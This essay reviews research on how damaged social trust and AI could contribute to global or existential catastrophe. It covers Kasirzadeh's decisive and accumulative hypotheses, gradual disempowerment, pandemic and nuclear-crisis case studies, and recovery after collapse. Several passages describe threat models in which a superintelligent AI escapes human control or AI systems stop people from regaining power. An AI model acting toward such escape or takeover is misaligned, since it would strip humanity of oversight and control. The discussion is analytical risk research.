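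Early warning signs have a poor record in social systems. In 2016, Vishwesha Guttal and colleagues reported finding no sign that stock markets recovered more slowly from small shocks before major crashes, although prices did become more variable. Carl Boettiger and Alan Hastings had warned in 2012 that researchers who study only systems that collapsed will find apparent warnings that arose by chance. Polls on trust are even less suitable than share prices for measuring recovery, because an annual poll can't show whether a one-point dip lasted two months or ten.

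The economist Timur Kuran argued in 1989 that revolutions surprise even their participants, because people conceal their discontent until they see others express it. A few months after the Berlin Wall fell, pollsters asked East Germans whether, a year earlier, they had expected the revolution, and 76% said it had completely surprised them. A society could therefore be close to sudden change even though its survey results have shifted little.

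### Decisive and accumulative catastrophes

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, applies similar reasoning to existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Kasirzadeh distinguishes two ways AI could cause one. Under the decisive hypothesis, the cause is an abrupt event, typically a superintelligent AI escaping human control. Under the accumulative hypothesis, many smaller harms gradually weaken society until a trigger causes a collapse from which it can't recover.

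She compares the two in four stages, which she takes from systems analysis, the study of how the parts of a complex system affect one another:

1. Something disturbs the system. On the decisive hypothesis this is one superintelligent AI. On the accumulative hypothesis it is many ordinary AI systems, each causing limited harm.
2. The disturbance spreads. A superintelligence could reach almost everything, while the harm from ordinary systems spreads through particular clusters, such as financial markets or news media.
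3. The effects grow. A superintelligence uses each gain in power to make the next. In the accumulative case, separate harms make each other worse and society becomes less able to correct itself.
4. The system crosses a threshold and changes abruptly.

Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative hypothesis with a "perfect storm" scenario set in 2040. By then automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control over 70% of the world's wealth. Governments watch people so closely that many of them censor themselves, and convincing fakes have made rational public debate nearly impossible. Attackers then use AI to knock out power grids on three continents at once. Markets crash and riots break out. People who already distrust the news and one another can't agree on how to restore order, governments are too busy at home to help each other, and regional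 conflicts grow into larger wars.

It is believable that damaged trust, though not the cause of the blackouts, would make it harder to recover from them. But the scenario only weakly supports the accumulative hypothesis, because losing the power grids of three continents would be a disaster for any society. A stronger example would begin with an attack that a healthy society could survive.

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations collapsed without ending humanity's prospects. She replies that the modern world is far more connected, as COVID-19 showed when an outbreak in one region disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that harm can spread quickly, but not that people couldn't recover, since world output passed its 2019 level in 2021. She sees no inherent reason to think the accumulative hypothesis is less plausible than the decisive one, but she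 doesn't estimate the probability of either. She also leaves open how anyone would recognise that a threshold was near.

### Losing influence without a collapse

Some harms might never lead to a collapse. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) defines "gradual or accumulative" loss of control as a single category in which a critical event triggers a catastrophe, as Kasirzadeh does. But its example is a scenario of steady job losses that needs no such event.

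*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could permanently lose control of their future while the economy grows and governments keep working. Companies and governments serve ordinary people as well as they do partly because of votes and consumer choices, but the paper argues that their need for people matters more. Workers have received around 60% of America's national income for over a century, and most of what companies sell goes to people who earned their money by working. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd.

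If AI could do nearly all of this work better and more cheaply, companies and governments would have less reason to serve the public. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to states funded by oil revenue, which can ignore their taxpayers. The change could happen without anyone planning it, because a company that insists on human decisions may lose business to one that doesn't, and governments fear falling behind their rivals.

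In the milder version, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people may be richer than ever but have less and less influence over what happens. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet even basic needs, for example because AI-run businesses can outbid them for land and energy. Solving the problem in one area can move it to another. If a government taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, people would depend on the state instead of employers, and the state would no longer need their work or taxes.

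People would find it hard to regain control of their government because they would have lost the means of doing so. A strike achieves little if nobody needs the strikers' work, and a government with AI-run surveillance and police might stop a protest before it began. Surveys of trust might not detect the loss of control, because citizens satisfied with low crime and efficient public services could go on trusting a government they no longer controlled.

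Kulveit and colleagues write that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for preventing this. They suggest measuring human influence, requiring human oversight of critical decisions and taxing income from AI, but expect limits on AI to be mostly stopgaps. Their forecast depends on AI replacing people in nearly every kind of work, including policing and war. Norway also makes the comparison with oil states less discouraging, because it had strong democratic institutions before it found oil and has remained democratic since. This suggests that such institutions can survive a large source of income that doesn't come from taxpayers. However, Norway still needs its people's labour and taxes, so it is only a partial test.

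### Whether there must be a decisive moment

A gradual catastrophe can have a decisive moment that isn't dramatic. In the equation, trust passes its tipping point after a long, unremarkable decline. Similarly, the last year in which people could have regained control from AI might look much like the year before. Gradual disempowerment could therefore fit the philosopher Toby Ord's 2020 claim that an existential catastrophe must by its nature be "the decisive moment of human history", when humanity failed, even though the claim seems to exclude it. Kasirzadeh quotes Ord's claim as a statement of the decisive view. As Kulveit and colleagues note, Bostrom had already described slow existential catastrophes in 2002, calling them whimpers, and pointed out that early choices could determine whether one happened.

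There might be no last year in which people could regain control. Suppose their chance of doing so fell by three percentage points a year, from 95% to 5% over 30 years. No single year would be decisive, but the loss would be as great as if it had happened overnight. Greaves's *Concepts of existential catastrophe* examines definitions based on how much value is lost, or how much the expected value of the future falls. Such a definition can cover a 30-year decline if the whole decline counts as one event. Ord's condition is therefore reasonable as a requirement that the loss be permanent, but too strict if it means the loss must be sudden.

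### Would people let it happen?

Petr Jedlička, of the Czech Academy of Sciences, thinks that people would fight back. In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), Jedlička objects that Kasirzadeh's account and that of Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that makes matters worse but leave out negative feedback, which counteracts a change. Both also give little attention to conflict and collective action, so society appears to slide into disaster without much opposition. Workers have resisted new machines before. English textile workers known as Luddites broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots, which began in 1830. Jedlička also expects the United States, China and the European Union to adopt AI at different speeds and under different rules, which makes a uniform worldwide decline less likely.

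Adding people's response to the equation shows how much this objection could matter. Suppose that for every 0.1 that trust falls below its ordinary level of 1, people improve conditions by 0.05, for example by passing laws against fraud. Trust then drops suddenly when conditions, not counting these repairs, reach −0.64 instead of −0.385. It recovers once they return to −0.36; without repairs, they would have to exceed +0.385. If repairs improved conditions by at least as much as trust fell, there would be no tipping point. But people could also respond by rioting or attacking the courts. If this worsened conditions by 0.05 for every 0.1 of lost trust, the drop would come at −0.21.

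Jedlička somewhat overstates what the two accounts omit. Kasirzadeh allows for temporary recoveries, includes riots in her scenario and mentions negative feedback as a subject for further research. Kulveit and colleagues propose countermeasures and explain why protest might fail. But neither account shows that resistance would fail, and past resistance has had mixed results. The British government sent thousands of troops against the Luddites and made machine-breaking punishable by death. The Swing Riots had more influence. Toke Aidt and Raphaël Franck found in 2015 that places near the riots became more likely to elect supporters of parliamentary reform in 1831, which helped bring about the Reform Act of 1832.

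Jedlička's more recent example is the Hollywood writers' strike of 2023, which lasted 148 days and won limits on how studios could use AI. The strike also illustrates Kulveit and colleagues' reply, because it worked while the studios still needed writers. If AI could write the films, a strike would save the studios money. Much therefore depends on whether people act while they still have this power.

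Jedlička thinks people might act very early. He uses the term "social singularity" for an abrupt social change that people bring about because they expect AI to transform the world, possibly before it has. He accepts that a failed revolt could strengthen those in power, that society could follow the gradual path for years before any revolt, and that people could still lose control of AI permanently. He also accepts that nobody can reliably predict such upheavals.

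Kasirzadeh's claim that accumulated damage lets smaller shocks cause a collapse still holds despite this criticism, as long as people don't repair the damage as fast as it builds up. Her claim that the collapse could be permanent already needed better support before Jedlička's objection. Kulveit and colleagues argue convincingly that people would lose much of their power if AI replaced them in nearly all work. Jedlička's objection is stronger against their forecast that people are likely to let that happen.

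Resistance, like any protest, also depends on common knowledge. The Hollywood writers could see on the picket lines how many others had joined, but people who learned about such changes from a private chat with an AI assistant might not know how many others objected.

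## From damaged trust to a civilisation-scale catastrophe

A society could permanently lose much of its trust and still be far from catastrophe. Fraud would be more common, lawsuits would take longer, and some people would refuse medicines that could save them. People in many countries already live with these problems. The fourth premise of the argument is about much larger disasters.

*Systemic contributions to global catastrophic risk* (Arnscheidt, Beard and colleagues, 2025) defines a global catastrophe as a catastrophic loss of life and well-being across the world, and suggests the death of 10% of humanity, today over 800 million people, as a rough guide to its size. The Second World War killed about 3% of the world's population, and even high estimates of COVID-19 deaths come to less than 0.4%. The paper defines a global collapse as a rapid change that leaves the world's economy and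 institutions unable to meet most people's material needs.

An existential catastrophe also has to be permanent, so a plague that killed half of humanity would not be one if the survivors eventually rebuilt. A worldwide dictatorship that nobody could ever overthrow might be existential even if it killed relatively few people. Cremer and Kemp (2024) object in *Democratising Risk* that definitions based on lost value depend on ethical views that most people don't share. Nearly everyone would call extinction a catastrophe, so their objection matters more for cases like the dictatorship.

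False rumours can lead directly to killings. In India in 2018, mobs killed at least 20 people after rumours about child kidnappers spread on WhatsApp. But distrust and rumours could contribute to 800 million deaths only if combined with something far deadlier.

### Hazard, vulnerability and exposure

Liu, Lauta and Maas (2024), in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, argue that research on existential risk has concentrated on spectacular causes, such as superintelligent AI, and neglected the weaknesses that could let a lesser shock do as much harm. They adapt a formula from disaster research:

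risk = hazard × vulnerability × exposure.

If the hazard is an earthquake, badly built houses make people vulnerable to it, and their exposure depends on how many of those houses stand in an earthquake zone.

Their list of vulnerabilities includes deep-rooted distrust of governments and public media, because it weakens the response to disasters. People can build stronger houses even though they can't stop an earthquake, and in the formula, halving the vulnerability lowers the risk as much as halving the hazard would.

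Arnscheidt and colleagues add the idea of amplification, in which a hazard causes far more damage than its direct impact. In March 2021, a container ship blocked the Suez Canal and cost billions of dollars in lost trade. People's reactions can amplify a hazard too. When food prices jump, governments often restrict exports to protect their citizens, which usually pushes prices up further. A government that doubts its neighbours' promises to keep trading has more reason to restrict exports.

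Few hazards are large enough to cause a catastrophe on this scale. A 2023 United Nations report, described in *What could go wrong?*, considered 302 hazards and picked out ten with particular potential to escalate into a global or existential catastrophe. The formula also omits the fact that distrust can make a hazard more likely, as well as making people more vulnerable to it. For example, two governments that don't believe each other's assurances are more likely to go to war.

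### How a risk factor changes the odds

Ord discusses risk factors, such as war between great powers, in *The Precipice* (2020). He measures a factor's contribution by comparing the total risk of existential catastrophe today with what it would be if the factor were as low as possible. The same method works for global catastrophes.

Suppose there is a 1% chance each year of a hazard that could cause a global catastrophe, and that the response to it fails 10% of the time. The chance of catastrophe is then 0.1% a year, and over a century it is

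1 − (1 − 0.01 × 0.1)¹⁰⁰ = 9.5%.

If damaged trust raised the failure rate to 20%, the chance of a catastrophe over a century would be about 18%, even though the hazard would be no more common than before.

| How often the response fails | Chance of catastrophe over a century |
|---|---|
| 10% | 9.5% |
| 11% | 10.4% |
| 20% | 18.1% |
| 50% | 39.4% |

The effect is larger if the same distrust weakens the response to several hazards. With three independent hazards of this kind, raising the failure rate from 10% to 20% raises the chance of at least one catastrophe from 26% to 45%. The effect is smaller if people rebuild trust. With one hazard, a failure rate of 20% for the first 20 years and 10% for the next 80 gives an 11.3% chance of catastrophe, less than two percentage points higher than if trust had never fallen.

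These numbers are invented, and the conclusion depends heavily on them. If distrust raised the failure rate only from 10% to 11%, it would add less than one percentage point to the risk over a century. Nobody has measured how distrust affects the response to a hazard this large, so the evidence has to come from smaller disasters.

### A failed response to a pandemic

COVID-19 provides the most data. *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues, 2022) compared 177 countries and territories from January 2020 to September 2021. It adjusted infection rates for differences that governments could hardly change during a pandemic, such as altitude, season and income, then looked for links with 28 other factors. Official scores for pandemic preparedness had no clear link with infections. Countries where more people trusted one another or their government had fewer infections.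 Among richer countries, those with more trust also vaccinated more people.

If these links are causal, raising trust between people in every country to at least Denmark's level would have cut infections worldwide by about 40%. Doing the same for trust in government would have cut them by 13%. Neither kind of trust was clearly linked to the share of infected people who died.

Bollyky and colleagues say that their study was not designed to establish causes. Because it tested each factor separately, the link it found between trust and infections may partly reflect inequality and corruption, which often accompany low trust between people and could raise infections by themselves. Cause and effect could also run the other way, because people may lose trust in a government that handles a pandemic badly. The study used trust surveys from 2017 to 2021, some of which took place during the pandemic.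 *In trust we trust*, a study of excess deaths in Europe, reduces this problem by using a survey from July 2019, before the pandemic began.

The infection figures are also uncertain. They come from a model by the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME), which put infections at 988 per 1,000 people in Afghanistan and 1 per 1,000 in China. The model drew on the institute's estimates of excess deaths, which five letters in the Lancet later criticised. Ariel Karlinsky, who co-wrote one of them, discusses the letters in *Lancet finally publishes letters shooting down erroneous excess mortality estimates* (2023). Bollyky and colleagues had repeated their analysis without the adjustment for excess deaths, and the link with trust held in nearly all such checks. The criticism therefore casts more doubt on the 40% figure than on the existence of a link. *Trust and the Coronavirus Pandemic*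 points out that the way countries report deaths may itself vary with trust, a related problem for studies that use official death counts.

Casey (2023), in *Covid-19*, examined deaths in about 35 mostly rich countries, using measures of trust from before the pandemic. By mid-November 2020, each extra percentage point of trust in government was associated with about 7.5 fewer deaths per million people. The link with trust weakened as the pandemic continued. Most of the other studies Casey reviews found that trust helped, but one study of 107 countries found that trust between people was associated with more deaths. Its explanation was that people who trust their friends to be healthy may see less need for precautions around them.

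Even a modest effect on behaviour can matter if an outbreak is close to the point where it starts to grow. Suppose each infected person would infect three others if nobody took precautions, and that people who take them infect 80% fewer. If 85% of people take precautions, each infected person infects 0.96 others on average, and the outbreak slowly fades. If 75% do, the average is 1.2, and the outbreak grows. After 20 rounds of infection, 100 new cases per round become about 44 if 85% take precautions, and about 3,800 if 75% do.

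The weakest step in this route is the one from COVID-19 to a disease that could kill a tenth of humanity, because fear of such a disease might lead people to take precautions whether or not they trusted the government. Ebola gives some reason to doubt that fear would be enough. In 2018 Patrick Vinck and colleagues surveyed 961 adults in two Congolese cities during an outbreak that killed about two-thirds of the people known to have caught it. About a quarter did not believe the outbreak was real, and people who held such beliefs were less willing to be vaccinated. Health workers still ended the outbreak in 2020, after about 2,300 deaths. But Ebola spreads much less easily than COVID-19, so this success offers only limited reassurance about a disease that is both deadly and highly contagious.

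### Crises imagined in workshops

Experts have also tried to work out how distrust might affect hypothetical disasters. In September 2025, the British think tank Demos and a security research centre at the Alan Turing Institute gathered 30 people from universities, industry and government to develop four crisis scenarios, much as Seger's team had done for *Tackling threats to informed decision-making in democratic societies*. *Epistemic Security for Crisis Resilience* (Seger et al., 2026) reports the results.

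In one crisis, deepfakes falsely blame a minority for a chemical attack by the far right, which leads to revenge attacks. In another, corrupted digital records and evidence that nobody can verify undermine the courts. In a third, a foreign power uses its control of digital infrastructure to cripple Britain's essential services. Seger (2026), in *Why Crisis Resilience Depends on Epistemic Security*, describes the fourth, a financial crash, in most detail:

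1. A hostile state spends months spreading exaggerated but believable stories about the weakness of British banks.
2. Someone discovers small but real thefts from bank accounts, and the campaign presents them as evidence of a cover-up.
3. People stop believing official reassurances. Deepfakes of trusted financial figures tell them to act.
4. So many customers try to move their money that banking apps fail, which looks like further proof.
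5. One bank needs emergency help from the government, and the public takes this as confirmation that the whole system is collapsing.

Most of these steps have a precedent, including the rumour about Metro Bank in 2019. Seger also mentions the riots that followed a killing in Southport in July 2024, when false claims about the attacker's identity spread before officials released reliable information. She says earlier workshops like this one anticipated communication failures during COVID-19 and events like the riots. That is some evidence that the method is useful, but she doesn't say how many of the workshops' other predictions failed.

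Experts asked to imagine a crisis can usually do so, and a chain of plausible steps can still be improbable. If each of the five steps had a 50% chance of following the last, the whole sequence would have about a 3% chance. All four crises are also national disasters in which Britain could hope for help from abroad, and none comes close to killing a tenth of humanity.

The workshops are better evidence about what might help. The experts found no single remedy, but seven areas for action came up in all four crises: local news, media literacy, records of where content comes from, cyber-security, the management of AI risks, crisis procedures for online platforms, and emergency planning that covers false information as well as physical damage. Most of these would be useful even if the risk of a civilisation-scale disaster were tiny. Crisis procedures seem especially promising because officials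 and companies can agree on them in advance, when they have time to work out who should do what.

### False information between nuclear powers

War between nuclear powers could cause a global catastrophe more directly. In 2022 Lili Xia and colleagues estimated that a nuclear war between India and Pakistan could kill over two billion people, mainly through famine, because smoke from burning cities would block sunlight and ruin harvests. Other researchers expect much less smoke, which would mean far fewer deaths.

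India and Pakistan fought for four days in May 2025, after gunmen killed 26 people in Indian-administered Kashmir. A deepfake appeared to show a Pakistani military spokesman admitting the loss of two aircraft. It received hundreds of thousands of views, and several Indian news outlets reported it as genuine. People also passed off clips from a video game as combat footage, and Indian television channels falsely reported that India's navy had attacked the port of Karachi.

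There is no good public evidence that any of this changed a military decision. Armies and governments have their own radar, pilots and intelligence, so they depend much less on videos than the public does. On 10 May the two armies' directors of military operations agreed by telephone to stop fighting. False reports of victory may even have made this easier, since both governments could tell their citizens they had won.

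Direct lines of communication between rival governments are the main reason to doubt that a fake video would start a nuclear war. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a direct link in 1963, because messages between their leaders had travelled slowly during the Cuban missile crisis. The link carried text, partly because spoken words are easier to misunderstand.

But people can misuse or ignore these channels. In November 2008, during the terrorist attack on Mumbai, a man pretending to be India's foreign minister telephoned Pakistan's president and threatened him with war. Pakistan put its air force on high alert before learning that the call was a hoax. The caller didn't use a cloned voice, and AI would make such a call more convincing. Calling back on a known number would expose most impostors, if leaders had time. A channel is also useless if one side won't answer. In February 2023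 China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

Leaders who know the truth may still face a misinformed public. In July 1870 the Prussian leader Otto von Bismarck shortened a telegram about a meeting between his king and the French ambassador so that it read like an insult, then released it to the press. Crowds in Paris called for war, and France declared it six days later. The doctored telegram clearly helped to start the war, but many French politicians had already wanted one.

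The danger is greatest when leaders have only minutes to decide. Liu and colleagues note that some governments knowingly keep themselves vulnerable to an accidental nuclear war. They plan to launch their missiles on warning of an attack, even though warnings can be false, because they think this readiness deters their enemies. Under such a policy, false information inside the warning system would be far more dangerous than a fake video on social media. Preventing it depends mostly on cyber-security and good engineering, and little on public trust in the news.

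### Agreeing on how dangerous AI is

Damaged trust could also prevent people from agreeing on the dangers of AI. Liu and colleagues suggest that unemployment, cyberattacks and propaganda caused by AI could leave the public so anxious and distrustful that governments pass hasty, harmful regulations. These trends could also make it harder for countries to cooperate on AI and other dangers. Companies might encourage the confusion. Arnscheidt and colleagues describe how fossil fuel companies ran a disinformation campaign about climate change for decades. An AI company that wanted to do the same would have better tools, and it could dismiss a leaked recording of a dangerous incident as a fake.

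The most direct route from damaged trust to an existential catastrophe depends on the premise that AI could permanently take control away from people. That premise is disputed, and not only among people who distrust one another. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics for eight weeks of reading and discussion. At the end, the typical worried participant still put the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 at about 20%, while the typical sceptic put it at about 0.1%. The two groups had read much of the same material and discussed it in good faith, so more trust and better information would not necessarily produce agreement.

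The weakest step in this argument is the assumption that people would act if they agreed. Arnscheidt and colleagues attribute the rapid development of AI largely to economic and geopolitical competition. A company that knows a system is risky may still build it because it expects a rival to. People can also act without full agreement. In 1987 governments agreed to limit the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, although scientists had not yet established how much of the loss the chemicals had caused.

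Countries can also make agreements without trusting each other. In 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy all their medium-range land-based missiles and let each other's inspectors check. An agreement on AI would need something comparable, such as inspections of data centres. If AI made it easy to forge the records that inspectors rely on, such an agreement would be harder to reach. This narrower danger seems more plausible than a general breakdown of agreement, because governments would need reliable evidence before they limited their own AI development.

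### Societies that survive distrust

Many societies function with very little generalised trust. In recent rounds of the World Values Survey, fewer than one in ten Brazilians said that most people could be trusted, yet Brazil holds regular elections and has one of the world's largest economies. More than 80% of Brazilians had at least one dose of a COVID-19 vaccine, probably because many of them trusted the national vaccination programme even though they didn't trust strangers. This is good evidence that a few trusted institutions can make up for a lack of trust elsewhere. But Brazil also relied on vaccines and ingredients imported from other countries, and such help would be harder to get if trust broke down everywhere at once.

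Past societies also survived with far worse information. When the Black Death reached Europe in 1347, nobody knew what caused it. Rumours that Jews had poisoned the wells led to massacres in hundreds of towns. The plague killed between a third and a half of Europeans, but the Church and most kingdoms survived.

Arnscheidt and colleagues give three reasons why modern societies may be more vulnerable than earlier ones. First, countries depend on one another more. Air travel, for example, grew from two billion passengers a year in 2000 to four billion in 2019, which lets diseases spread faster. Second, the world has fewer alternatives if something fails. It relies, for instance, on a small number of staple crops that a few countries and companies dominate. Third, most people now depend on technology such as industrial fertiliser, and on systems that no individual fully understands. Unlike a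 medieval village, a modern city can't grow its own food if it distrusts its neighbours.

Arnscheidt and colleagues illustrate the effect of closer connections with 100 ladders leaning against a wall. If someone ties the ladders together, each is much less likely to fall, but if they do fall, they all fall at once. This trade-off makes the overall effect hard to judge. Trade has made local famines rarer because food can come from elsewhere, and modern science produced a COVID-19 vaccine in less than a year. Arnscheidt and colleagues think that, for global catastrophic risk, the greater danger of very large disasters outweighs these benefits. That is plausible, but like Manheim's fragile world hypothesis, it rests more on examples and general reasoning than on measurement.

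### Recovery after a collapse

People usually rebuild after a civilisation collapses. Greece lost its writing system after its palaces fell around 1200 BC, but adopted a new alphabet about 400 years later. The city of Rome shrank from perhaps a million people to a few tens of thousands, while the eastern half of the empire survived for centuries. Collapse also tends to be gradual, which is partly why Liu and colleagues call it boring. Modern countries can recover much faster. West Germany and Japan, which the Second World War left in ruins, had passed their pre-war economic output by the mid-1950s.

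These recoveries are weaker evidence about a global collapse, because they all had outside help. Greek traders learned the alphabet from the Phoenicians, and the United States gave West Germany and Japan food and money. After a worldwide collapse, there might be no one to learn from or to provide aid. Arnscheidt and colleagues think it is unclear whether people could recover. They also warn of latent risks, which do no harm now but could after a catastrophe. For example, a city that imports its food might have no other source if world trade stopped.

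However, the survivors would have advantages that the ancient Greeks lacked. If 90% of people died, about 800 million would remain, roughly as many as were alive in 1750. They would have scrap metal, printed textbooks and the knowledge that germs cause disease. AI-written falsehoods might fill whatever digital records survived, but they couldn't alter books printed before 2022. Unless something else killed the survivors, a global collapse would probably not be permanent. This counts against the most severe version of Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis. Recovery would be much less likely if AI systems, or a government that controlled them, could stop the survivors from rebuilding.
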